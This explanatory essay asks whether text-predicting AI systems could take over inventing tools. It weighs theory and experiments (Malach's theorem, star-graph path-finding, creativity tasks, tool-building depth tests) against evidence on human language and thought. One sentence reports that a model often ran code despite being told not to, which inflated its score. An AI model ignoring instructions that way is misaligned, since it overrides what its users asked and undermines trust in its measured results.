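# Could a system trained to predict text take over the invention of tools without thinking as people do?

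## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its developers run it over a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models, and people now use them to write software, check proofs and suggest experiments.

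These uses have made an argument about invention more persuasive. Its premises are that new tools begin as ideas and that people form ideas in language. It concludes that a specialised system that has learned language well enough could take over conceiving new tools without general intelligence, the broad competence across tasks that people have. A "tool" here is anything that someone makes or adapts to serve a purpose, including programs, methods and mathematical techniques as well as hammers.

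The argument has no founding text, though parts of it appear in writing on other subjects. In *Languages as designed latent spaces*, Barretto argues that language and intelligence are separating, and that language models remain narrow AI working inside a space that people laid out for them. Barretto sees this as a limit, but the argument about tools is that such narrow systems could still take over invention.

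### Four premises

1. *Tools begin as ideas.* Somebody conceives a tool before anybody builds it. Studies of human inventors bear on this premise. If many tools came out of handling materials, with the idea arriving late, it weakens.
2. *Ideas are, or can be, authored in language.* On the strong reading, inventors do their thinking in words. On the weak one, an idea can reach the page in enough detail for a skilled person to build from it, however it arose. The weak reading covers what the system has to put out. It doesn't cover what the system has to learn from, because inventors may rely on tacit knowledge, skill that they exercise but have never written down. Studies of inventors are again the evidence.
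3. *A good enough model of language can author such ideas.* Most of the dispute is here, and four kinds of evidence bear on it: formal theory about what prediction can teach, controlled tests in which a model must come up with a tool, models whose training text stops at some past date, and the record of systems already at work.
4. *Doing so need not reproduce human cognition.* Experiments on what models represent internally, set beside what psychologists know of people, bear on this one.

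A critic can reject one premise and accept the rest. For example, they might agree that every tool starts as an idea and that a model may think in its own way, but deny that text contains what an inventor needs to know.

### Using, repurposing, making and conceiving

Drawing a circle shows the difference between using a tool, repurposing an object, making a tool and conceiving one. Someone who draws the circle with a compass is using a tool. Someone who runs a pencil round the base of a teapot is repurposing an object, probably in a way the potter never had in mind. They have noticed an affordance, which is an action that an object's shape, material or state makes possible. Someone who cuts a disc out of card to a known pattern, to trace around, is making a tool. Conceiving a tool means forming an idea of it specific enough for a skilled person to build it. The first person to imagine a compass,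 with two hinged legs, a point on one and a marker on the other, must have done this.

The claim is about conceiving new tools. Much of what AI developers call "tool use" is a model sending a query to a calculator or database that engineers have already built, so a high score for it is little evidence that the model can invent tools. Repurposing an object is closer to invention, since it requires seeing a use for it beyond its usual function, but the object already exists.

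How much work remains after someone conceives a tool also depends on the tool. Writing out a program or a proof technique in full is most of the work of making it, but a fully described pump still has to be built. A system that outputs only text can therefore get much further with software and mathematics than with hardware, and its successes in software and mathematics are weak evidence about how it would do with hardware.

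### What next-token prediction rewards

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, short sequences that are each about the length of a word, as BorisTheBrave (2026) explains in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then looks up which token the writer actually used and charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is the average of these charges over the N tokens of the training text:

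loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(actual token | all the tokens before it)

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) expresses this quantity as a sum over the whole corpus. Dividing the sum by N gives an average and doesn't change which model is best.

Suppose a text runs "To trace a circle without a compass, use a", and the model gives "ruler" a probability of 0.5 and "teapot" 0.02. (The teapot comes from an experiment on finding new uses for objects; the probabilities are made up.) The loss at that point is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the word the writer used next, which is 1 bit for "ruler" and about 5.6 bits for "teapot".

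A ruler guides a pencil along a straight line, and the round base of a teapot guides it round a circle. The loss does not measure this difference. Suppose that out of every hundred writers who reach that point, fifty put "ruler", two put "teapot" and the rest put other things. The model above matches them exactly. If we swap its two numbers, so that "teapot" gets 0.5 and "ruler" gets 0.02, the new model gives better advice. But its average loss at this point is about 2.2 bits higher (0.5 × 5.6 + 0.02 × 1, against 0.5 × 1 + 0.02 × 5.6), so training would push it back towards "ruler".

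*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes the training objective as "effectively treating frequency as truth". *TRACE* (2026) argues that a model relying only on such frequency-based associations tends to give the familiar answer rather than the best-supported one. Both papers argue from the training objective and do not measure invention, but they matter to premise 3 because, almost by definition, few people have written about a new tool.

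Some texts are closer than others to what works, though, because people also write down what happened when they tried things. After "She turned the teapot over, ran the pencil round its base and got a perfect", the next word depends on a fact about teapots, and a model that has somehow picked up the fact will predict that word better. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* bases the optimistic case on this. Predicting a fever from a bat farmer's cough is harder than writing up the case as a doctor would, since the doctor only has to record that the fever followed. According to the essay, a network that keeps getting better at such predictions ends up encoding a theory of the disease, and there is no clear limit to how far this could go.

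That argument describes a pressure, which does not guarantee a result. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that fitting the observed text does not by itself identify which mechanism produced it, so a system can predict the text without having the right explanation for it.

An older forum post, *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, denies premise 3. Each layer of a neural network combines the outputs of the previous layer and passes the result through a simple function. The post concludes from this that a network can only recombine ideas it already has. This argument seems hasty. Many human tools are recombinations of familiar parts (a drawing compass is two sticks and a hinge), so a system that only recombined ideas could still conceive many new tools. The step from how layers combine numbers to how a system combines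 ideas also needs an argument.

### Three things called "next-token predictor"

People on both sides of this debate use the phrase for at least three things.

One is the training objective just described. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives real text instead of writing its own. It predicts all positions in parallel, each from the true words that came before, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out.

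Predicting text can also mean producing output one token at a time. When a trained model answers a question, it produces a token, adds it to the text, and processes the whole text again to produce the next. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that this process must be distinguished from the training objective, because critics blame the two interchangeably for the same failures. The two are separable in principle, since a network trained only by trial and error on scored answers could still produce its answers one token at a time.

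The phrase also stands for whatever mechanism training has built inside the network. This sense matters most for invention, but it is the one we can learn least about from the phrase itself. A network can compute things that don't help it predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces how this happens in models of simple functions, of the board game Othello and of language. Part of the reason is that later positions in a text draw on what the network computed at earlier ones, so when the network makes an error on a later token, training adjusts the earlier computations too.

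The argument "It only predicts the next token, so it can't invent" therefore draws a conclusion about a model's mechanism from its training objective or from the way it produces output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy, because a true low-level description of a system is not enough to establish what the system can do. The critics are partly right, though. The training objective shapes a model, and knowing the objective helps predict where the model will do badly, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*.

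Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the fullest version of the argument from levels. An outer process designs a learner. Evolution designed the human brain, and AI companies design their models. The learner then improves by a rule, which for the companies' models is mainly next-token prediction. For brains, Alexander says, the rule is predictive coding, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Learning by this rule produces mechanisms that need not resemble the rule. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is still thinking about arithmetic.

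His main example comes from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who studied how the model predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. They found that Claude represents positions along the line as points on helices in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those shapes. So a mechanism that learned to predict tokens can be much more than a table of which token tends to follow which. The example is limited here because counting characters is much simpler than inventing a compass.

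People disagree about what such findings show. DeLong (2025), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, quotes an essay that describes Claude as planning, based on evidence that it chooses a rhyme in advance and then writes the line to reach it. He prefers to call trained networks extremely flexible interpolation functions, and thinks words like "planning" mislead even as metaphors.

*Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes the strongest objection to Alexander. It accepts most of his argument, including that a system can acquire one capacity while being trained for another, but it rejects the comparison with people. Even if prediction explained all of human thought, it argues, people and language models would still predict different things. People predict motor commands, sensations and the internal state of their bodies, and evolution has been shaping those targets for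 a very long time, while a language model predicts tokens. Alexander calls the likeness very close but not exact, so the disagreement is partly about how much the difference matters.

It could matter a lot for tools. A person who turns over a teapot and thinks its base would do the job draws on a lifetime of predicting weights, edges and slips, while a model draws on what people wrote about teapots. If anything, the objection supports premise 4, which says only that a system could conceive tools in a different way from ours. But it gives a reason to doubt premise 3 wherever conceiving a tool depends on things that people feel and seldom describe. The argument from levels removes a bad reason for rejecting premise 3 but gives no positive reason to accept it.

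### What later training and outside software add

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early model. It continued the sentence with invented political history instead of answering, partly because GPT-2 is a weak model. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, giving the same plea for advice about overwork to two versions of one recent model, Ministral-3-8B. The base version continues the text because it has not been trained to treat the words as one side of a conversation.

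Developers train the text predictor further in two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, people or programs score them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that both stages change the internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged predictor.

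People disagree about how much credit these stages deserve. Piper gives them almost all of it. A reader of The Argument replied that the model is still a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training merely shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information was already in the base model. The reader is right that the model still produces text one token at a time. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same observation about models that write out their working before they answer. They generate text in the same way as before, and they write out the working because training rewarded it. But rewarding answers that pass a check is a different objective from matching what people write, and it can favor "teapot" over "ruler".

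A deployed system may also include software that searches the web, runs code, queries databases and feeds the results back to the model as new text. Lin reports that retrieving documents raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of factual questions by between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent over the same model without retrieval. He also cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such access scored between 0 and 0.44. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence of the software's effect because it uses the same model throughout.

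When a current system produces a new algorithm or enzyme design, pretraining, reinforcement learning, the search program, the test that selected the winner, and the people who posed the problem may all have contributed. The result alone therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction was enough. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a base model that can't conceive a tool may still be a useful part of a system that can.

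### Three versions of the claim

"Take over" can mean more or less, and the evidence looks quite different depending on which is meant.

In the assisting version, the system suggests tools and people choose among them. This requires little of the model, because many poor suggestions are tolerable if at least one is good and somebody can recognise it. Lin describes this pattern in art, where Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E for an exhibition and showed roughly 20.

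The tested-domain version of the claim is that the system takes over conception wherever an evaluator can score its proposals. An evaluator is a test, simulator, proof checker or experiment whose verdict doesn't depend on the model that made the proposal. A model that gives "teapot" a probability of 0.02 will propose it about once in fifty tries, and has about a 98 per cent chance of proposing it at least once in two hundred independent tries. A test that tries to draw the circle with each proposed object can then pick it out. The right idea therefore doesn't have to be the model's most probable answer, as long as its probability isn't hopelessly small. Lin notes that such searches work best where explicit criteria exist, and worse where people can't say, or don't agree, what a good result would be.

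In the open-ended version, the strongest version of the claim, the system takes over conception in general, including the choice of problem. An evaluator can rank ways of tracing a circle only after somebody has decided that circles are worth tracing, and here the system has to make that decision too.

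## What theory says next-token prediction can and cannot learn

Premise 3 is that a good enough model of language can produce ideas for new tools. It would be false if predicting text could never teach a network to solve hard problems, but nobody has proved such a limit. The broadest theorem in the area suggests that predicting text can teach this, but it assumes that the training text includes every step of the work, and most text doesn't.

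### What universality means

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that a next-token predictor trained on the right text can learn to approximate any fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs, if a computer can carry out that procedure efficiently. The theorem would cover conceiving tools if some program could do it efficiently.

The proof works even for a linear predictor, a very simple one that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and writes the token with the highest total. A linear predictor can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, directly from the input, but it can if it writes two intermediate tokens first. The first token is 1 if the bits add up to at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if they add up to 2, and 0 otherwise. The answer is the first token minus the second.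 For the bits 1 and 0, the predictor writes 1, 0 and then the answer 1. For 1 and 1, it writes 1, 1 and then the answer 0.

Any efficient program can be written as a circuit of such threshold steps, and Malach's predictor outputs the result of one step per token. This makes learning easy, because the training text includes the result of every step and so provides labelled examples for each one. Longer chains need more examples, because to keep the chance of an error anywhere in a chain of T tokens below ε, the learner has to keep the error on each token below ε/T.

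The theorem therefore holds only if the text spells out the intermediate steps. Malach gets this text by running a predictor that already simulates the target program and recording its output. Malach cites a 1984 result by Leslie Valiant that no algorithm can efficiently learn all efficient programs from inputs and final answers alone.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a problem requires its length complexity. In the parity problem, for example, the task is to tell whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Variants of gradient descent, the usual training method, need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to learn this from answers alone, which is about a billion for 30 bits. With intermediate tokens, parity can be learned efficiently, and the number of tokens needed grows only as the logarithm of n. A more powerful predictor that combines k bits at once needs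 about n/k tokens when its steps are themselves parities, but the computation needed to train it grows exponentially with k.

Malach also trained a fairly simple network to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that showed every step of the working. It got 96.9 per cent of unseen products exactly right, compared with 5.3 per cent for GPT-4. Both figures are from 2023, and the comparison favours a network built for one task, but it shows how much writing out the steps can help. *Position* (2025) derives Malach's theorem from a more general property, that efficient computations break down into pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. It conjectures that writing out steps helps because it gives the learner these pieces separately.

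Malach concludes that if some program amounts to general intelligence, next-token training could in theory produce it, though the data might need to include extremely long records of intermediate computation. The same applies to a program that conceives tools, but the data requirement is a serious problem there because nobody has such a program to record. Records from human inventors could be used instead, but only as far as the inventors wrote down their intermediate steps. A patent on a drawing compass would describe the legs and the hinge but probably leave out the abandoned sketches, so it would be closer to a final answer than to a chain of steps.

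### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

Even when a text contains every step, their order may hide how to find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a very small task to show this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. Suppose the centre is node 7 and there are two paths. One runs 7, 12, 40, 3 and the other runs 7, 25, 8, 61. The model reads all the links in random order, then the start, 7, and a goal, say 61. It has to write 7, 25, 8, 61. This is easy to do by working backwards, because only 8 leads to 61, only 25 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 25.

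Next-token training instead teaches the model to follow links without using the goal. When the model has to predict 8, its input already includes the correct nodes 7 and 25, so it can look up the single link that leaves 25. It can find 61 in the same way, by looking up the link that leaves 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

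The cheat fails for the first step because two links leave 7. To choose 25 over 12, the model has to trace the path all the way back from the goal. It could have learned to do this one link at a time from the later nodes, but once it predicts them by lookup, they produce almost no error and it learns nothing more from them. It then has to learn the whole trace from the error on the first step. That error doesn't reflect partial progress, because a single wrong lookup makes the trace end at an arbitrary node. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, the model has to search 100,000 combinations without any sign that it is close. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of operations the model has to chain together.

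The researchers trained three kinds of model on 200,000 graphs each: a small Transformer (the usual architecture for language models) from scratch, a larger one already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, the accuracy of all three was about one divided by the number of paths, which is what a model would score by picking a path at random. To check the cause, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node. In nearly every setting, the models followed that node's path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

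This differs from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error per token has only about a 13 per cent chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake, but a checker might catch the errors and let it try again. On the star graph, the model never learned the right first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking added afterwards could recover a plan from it. That seems too strong for their own task, because a program could sample several paths and keep the one that ends at the goal, which with five paths would take about five tries. But the number of tries multiplies with each further choice, and ten choices in a row with five options each allow nearly ten million combinations.

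Two changes to training fixed the failure, at least partly. The first reversed the target, so the model wrote the path from the goal back to the centre. Every step then became a lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the correct nodes in the input with uninformative placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most of the others the models couldn't fit even the training data.

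This does not contradict Malach's theorem. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, the missing working is the backward path, which their training text never supplies before the first step. The theorem would cover a model trained on examples that give the backward path and then the answer.

The failure is a risk wherever a later part of a text determined an earlier part. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories are like this, because the author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but they did not test this. Descriptions of tools could have the same problem. A description of a compass may begin with its two legs and hinge, and mention only at the end that it draws circles, which is why it has those parts.

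### Tasks with many right answers

The star graph has one correct path, whereas an inventor usually has many acceptable designs to choose from and wants one that nobody has produced. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, carried the argument over to tasks of this kind. They took their categories from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new patterns within a set of rules, and transformative creativity is of a further kind that they did not study. They built two tasks for each of the others:

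- *Sibling Discovery.* Each training example names two children and then their parent, all from a hidden network. The model has to produce new valid triplets.
- *Triangle Discovery.* The model has to name three nodes in a hidden network that all link to one another.
- *Circle Construction.* The model writes a jumbled list of links that someone could rearrange into a single closed loop.
- *Line Construction.* The same, except that the links form an open chain.

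The score is the share of outputs that obey the rule, do not appear in the training data and do not repeat one another. If a model writes 100 triplets and 60 obey the rule, but 40 of those are copied from the training data and 5 of the remaining 20 are repeats, it scores 15 per cent.

The Sibling Discovery task is an abstract version of a kind of joke, such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes the joke has to think of the sneakers first, though the word comes last. In the task, a model produces triplets of two children followed by their parent. The efficient way to do this is likewise to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. With 100 parents and 20 children each, that requires learning about 2,000 parent-child links. But in next-token training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can simply look the parent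 up and gets no practice in choosing one first. It then has to learn which second child can follow which first child, and there are about 40,000 such pairs.

The experimental results fit this account. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), using either ordinary next-token training or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture raised the score on the two discovery tasks nearly fivefold. In their tests, a small diffusion model, which fills in and refines all the tokens of a text over several rounds, also scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. The next-token models lost points mainly because they reproduced their training examples. Reversing the text would not fix this in general, because in every task except Sibling Discovery no token naturally comes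 first.

Part of the trouble came from where randomness entered the process. Software usually adds it at the output, by sampling among likely tokens. The researchers instead put a meaningless random string before each training example and a new one before each request. The models then gave varied and valid answers even when they always chose their most probable token. In the larger models, ordinary sampling without these strings produced almost nothing original. The researchers say they don't yet understand why the strings help.

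These results show that next-token training uses data inefficiently on such tasks, which is a weaker finding than the breakdown on the star graph. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows. That should help models trained on a large share of everything written, but less so in fields with few texts. The novelty tested is also modest, since each new triplet comes from the same network and follows the same rules. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or models that write out their working. When they tried news summaries, a more realistic task, larger models trained to predict several tokens at once produced only slightly more diverse summaries.

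### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a much stronger claim: language models cannot generate scientifically valid data beyond what their training covered. They describe a model by the date of its latest training text, the region that its training examples occupy, and the probabilities that it has learned. A task lies beyond the model's Novelty Horizon if it meets any of three conditions:

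- it needs an output outside the convex hull of the training examples, meaning the region made up of all their weighted averages;
- it needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain;
- it concerns information from after the final training date.

These conditions are definitions. In its formal argument, the paper treats "beyond the horizon" and "cannot reliably perform" as equivalent from the start rather than deriving failure from the conditions, so its case depends on an experiment.

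The researchers short-circuited a circuit whose diodes limit the voltage, and measured the current and voltage. They also had a language model write scripts to generate such measurements, once from basic circuit values and once from the full experimental procedure. The real readings departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, because current and voltage were measured by separate, noisy sensors. In the generated data the departure was about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error. Even when given the full procedure, the model put every voltage below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves almost linearly, and so missed the behaviour that made the experiment interesting.

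This is good evidence against using made-up readings in place of measurements. It's weak evidence about whether a system could invent tools, because a physicist who hadn't run the experiment would have to make up the readings too. Someone can think of a drawing compass without being able to predict how far its pencil will wobble on a given sheet of paper.

The first condition also depends on what "outside the training data" means, and the definition requires an "appropriate vector space" without specifying one. Suppose the training texts describe hinged objects and pointed objects but nothing that is both. If we give each design a 1 or a 0 for having a hinge and a 1 or a 0 for having a point, the known designs are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a compass is at (1, 1). The coordinates of any average of the known designs add up to 1, but the compass's add up to 2, so the compass is outside. If we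 instead describe each design by the average of its parts, the compass is at (½, ½), halfway between the known designs, so it is inside.

Kimuya and colleagues accept that a model can recombine patterns from its training data, but they place the diode circuit outside the hull of that data because of the particular combination of concepts it requires. If every new combination counts as outside, the bound is false. Malach's multiplication problems show this if each digit is written as a row of zeros with a single 1. Every unseen problem then lies outside the hull of the seen ones, since averaging different rows of zeros and ones always produces a fraction somewhere, yet the network solved nearly all of them. If "outside" means a new part, such as a material whose properties nobody has described, the bound is much more plausible, but it then doesn't rule out the many tools that people could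 assemble from known parts.

The second condition has a similar gap. The paper's examples of causal laws include Ohm's law and the standard diode equation, which both appear in textbooks. The definition can't settle whether a model can apply a law it has read, so that has to be tested.

An evaluator that returns new information weakens the bound further. If a laboratory builds the circuit that a system proposes and sends back the readings, the system has facts that its training data lacked, and its developers can train it on them. The guided condition in the experiment doesn't test this, because the model received the procedure but no readings. A model working alone still can't learn the result of an experiment if existing knowledge doesn't settle it. That limit matters most where experiments are slow or expensive.

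### Step-success probability

Conceiving a complicated tool may take many steps, so it also matters whether a model's proposals get worse as the chain grows. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua framed this question in 2025 with a scheme that they call the Diligent Learner. A model proposes one step at a time, a checker tests each step, and the search returns to the last good step when it gets stuck. The crucial number is the step-success probability, γ, the chance that the model's next proposal keeps a solution within reach. For a chain of at most T steps and an acceptable failure probability δ, the amount of search is on the order of

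T × log(T/δ) / γ

For 100 steps and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this is roughly 1,800 when γ is 1/2 and 184,000 when γ is 1/200, ignoring constant factors. The search remains feasible if γ stays above a fixed level however long the chain gets, but the guarantee is useless if γ keeps shrinking with depth.

*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a task to measure γ. A hidden circuit adds up a list of terms in GF(2), the arithmetic of 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each term equals 1 only when four particular input bits are all 1. At depth g, the model receives the first g terms, 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and the identity of one of the four bits in the next term. It has to find the other three among twelve candidates. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a guess succeeds about 0.45 per cent of the time.

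To solve a step, the model has to calculate the known terms' contribution to each example and cancel it. If the known terms add up to 1 modulo 2 and the output is 0, the new term must be 1. The three missing bits are on in every example where the new term is 1, and with enough such examples, they are the only bits that are. The circuit is designed to prevent shortcuts. Its terms are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the next. The known terms also scramble the outputs so thoroughly that a typical example provides almost no information about the new term until their contribution is cancelled.

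Small Qwen3 models did worse as depth increased, and by 31 known terms they were close to guessing. Koplow and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at depths of 31, 63 and 127. When these models could run code, they were right nearly every time, even at 127. When the researchers told them not to run code, performance fell substantially as depth grew, although Opus often ran it anyway, which inflated its score. Each model answered only 60 questions across all depths and both conditions.

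A revised version of the paper, retitled *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, also gives small models code execution, and their error rate stops growing with depth. Total token use stayed within about 35 per cent of the level without code, so the gain did not come simply from generating much more text. A single program was often not enough for a model with four billion parameters, which did better when it could run its code and use the result to correct the program.

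The original version concludes that tool design is a critical capability on the way to superintelligence, and that progress depends more on systems that can build and use tools than on deeper search. The experiment supports part of this. When the models wrote a program and a computer ran it, they avoided errors they made when calculating the answer themselves. But the programs performed familiar operations on a problem the researchers had already defined. In the circle-drawing example, this is closer to cutting out a disc to trace around than to conceiving the compass. The task also gives the model a correct history at every depth and allows exactly one correct next step. An inventor has neither advantage, so γ for invention could be much lower.

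### What the results restrict

Architecture matters less than the debate suggests. Malach's theorem holds for a predictor far simpler than any commercial model. On the star graph, two quite different architectures failed in the same way, and models of both kinds succeeded once the researchers reversed the text. Kimuya and colleagues attribute their horizon to the architecture of models that write one token at a time, but their three conditions don't refer to that architecture and would apply equally to a diffusion model with the same training data.

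The star-graph and creativity tasks do show a limit of next-token prediction, but only when it is trained on certain texts. It learns badly from writing in which the deciding idea comes late or never appears. Reversing the star-graph paths removed the problem without changing the training objective. This is a problem for the argument about tools, because people order their writing for readers and seldom in a way that shows a learner how they reached their ideas.

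None of the results puts a comparable limit on a whole system that can write out its working, run code and receive test results. The tested-domain version of the claim, in which an evaluator scores each proposal, fits the Diligent Learner scheme fairly well, as long as the model's proposals don't get too much worse as the search goes deeper. The theory offers much less support for the open-ended version. There is no obvious way to check whether a problem was well chosen, so the search guarantee doesn't apply, and Malach's theorem would require written examples of people choosing problems well, with their reasons set out step by step. We can't determine from theorems about prediction how much of that reasoning inventors do in words, or how much of it they could write down if they tried.

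## How far human inventors work in language

Premise 2 is that people author their ideas in language, or at least could. This raises the questions of whether inventors think in words and whether the written record holds enough for another kind of system to invent from. People often take evidence about one as evidence about the other. But an engineer might picture a drawing compass without words and then describe it so fully that any metalworker could make it. Another might talk through a whole design and leave no notes.

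### Reasoning without words

Brain damage, often from a stroke, can cause aphasia, the loss of much of a person's language. People with severe aphasia struggle both to form sentences and to understand them. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews what such people can still do. Some can do arithmetic and algebra, plan ahead, follow non-verbal instructions, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. The researchers who ran these tests checked that their patients had lost grammar and word meanings, rather than just the ability to speak or hear clearly.

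A few clear cases of people who can still reason about causes after losing the use of sentences are enough to show that such reasoning doesn't require sentences. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities, but their command of grammar and word meanings is close to typical. Fluency therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning in people. This is a reason to doubt that invention will follow from fluency in a system trained to predict text, but a limited one, because such a system learns from far more text than any person could read.

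Brain imaging has produced similar findings. Researchers first locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during a similar task without language, such as reading made-up words. They then measure activity in those areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language areas respond to listening, reading, speaking and writing, but show little activity during mathematics, formal logic, memory tasks and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Mathematics and logic engage a separate set of areas, the multiple demand network, which also handles unfamiliar problems.

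People also understand computer code mainly with the multiple demand network. This is a problem for the strong reading of premise 2, that inventors think in words, because a program is a tool made entirely of text. If programmers don't rely on their language areas even for code, designers of pumps seem unlikely to. A language model, however, handles code as it handles other text, by predicting it.

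The reviewers say that future work may still find a kind of thinking that needs the language areas. None of the tasks they list involves inventing a tool, although solving unfamiliar problems comes fairly close. Most adults with aphasia also had decades of language before losing it, so they may still be using concepts they learned through words. Deaf children who grow up for years with little or no access to any language, spoken or signed, are a better test of whether thinking depends on language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late.

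### Riley's argument against language models

In *Large Language Mistake*, an essay for The Verge, Benjamin Riley (2025) uses this evidence to criticize the AI industry. He argues that because chatbots are models of language and human thinking is largely independent of language, there is little reason to expect better language models to match human intelligence. He adds that removing language from a language model would leave nothing, while people who lose language can still think.

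The conclusion follows only if people's writing contains too little of their thinking for a system to learn from, and the brain evidence doesn't show that. The blogger rollofthedice2 makes this objection in *The Larger Language Mistake*, pointing out that two processes can occupy separate parts of the brain while one still carries information about the other. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves write that language "reflects" human thought and that it passes knowledge from one generation to the next. The sentence about a woman who drew a circle round the base of a teapot records a fact about teapots, whichever part of her brain she used to notice it. Rollofthedice2 also responds to the argument that a model has nothing left without language, replying that the same is true of a brain without neural activity.

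Riley allows that an AI system might reach human-level intelligence by a different route from ours, as chess programs reached human-level play. But he sees no obvious reason to think training on text will produce general intelligence rather than improvement on narrow tasks. The claim about tools concerns a specialised system, so someone could agree with him and still believe it.

Two of his other points bear more directly on invention. One is about tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bike. In a later post, he credits the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi and adds playing an instrument and solving a jigsaw as examples. rollofthedice2 replies that a detailed enough description of cycling lets a reader infer what cycling involves. That may be true, but inferring what a skill involves is different from having it, and someone designing a new pedal may need to know how to ride.

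Riley draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Richard Rorty to argue that great advances begin when somebody becomes dissatisfied with the existing way of describing the world. On this view, a system trained on existing descriptions has no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with them, so it can only remix what it has read. rollofthedice2 replies that human creativity may be remixing too, citing Einstein's debts to Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz, Poincaré and others. Neither offers a test that could settle the question. Riley's worry applies mainly to the open-ended version of the claim. In the tested-domain version, the evaluator's verdicts can keep the system searching even if it is never dissatisfied.

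### What a learner gets from words

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, give language a much larger role. They give two reasons it is useful to a learner. First, its compact representations make abstract ideas easier to reason about. Second, many people have worked on these representations over generations, so a learner receives abstractions that no single person would be likely to invent.

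Number words are the main example. Hardly anyone could invent a system of words for exact quantities, but children readily learn one. People who lack such words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers. The vocabulary of tools seems to work in the same way. "Hinge", "valve" and "filter" each name a solution that somebody once had to find, and each word applies across materials and sizes. A learner that knows "hinge" therefore already has part of the design for a drawing compass.

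This is also why Lupyan and colleagues expect a system to learn so much from prediction. Their argument, also made in the essay about the bat farmer's cough, is that a good enough predictor comes to model the causes behind the text. They describe what it learns as the world "through human eyes", which also suggests a limit, since the predictor learns about the world as people have noticed and described it.

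Some of their evidence about people conflicts with that of Fedorenko and colleagues. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning and had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. Average deficits in groups of patients are hard to interpret because strokes that damage the language areas often damage neighbouring areas too. Experiments on healthy people avoid that problem. Participants learned categories more easily when the categories had names, and had more trouble learning rules when the researchers interfered with their use of language.

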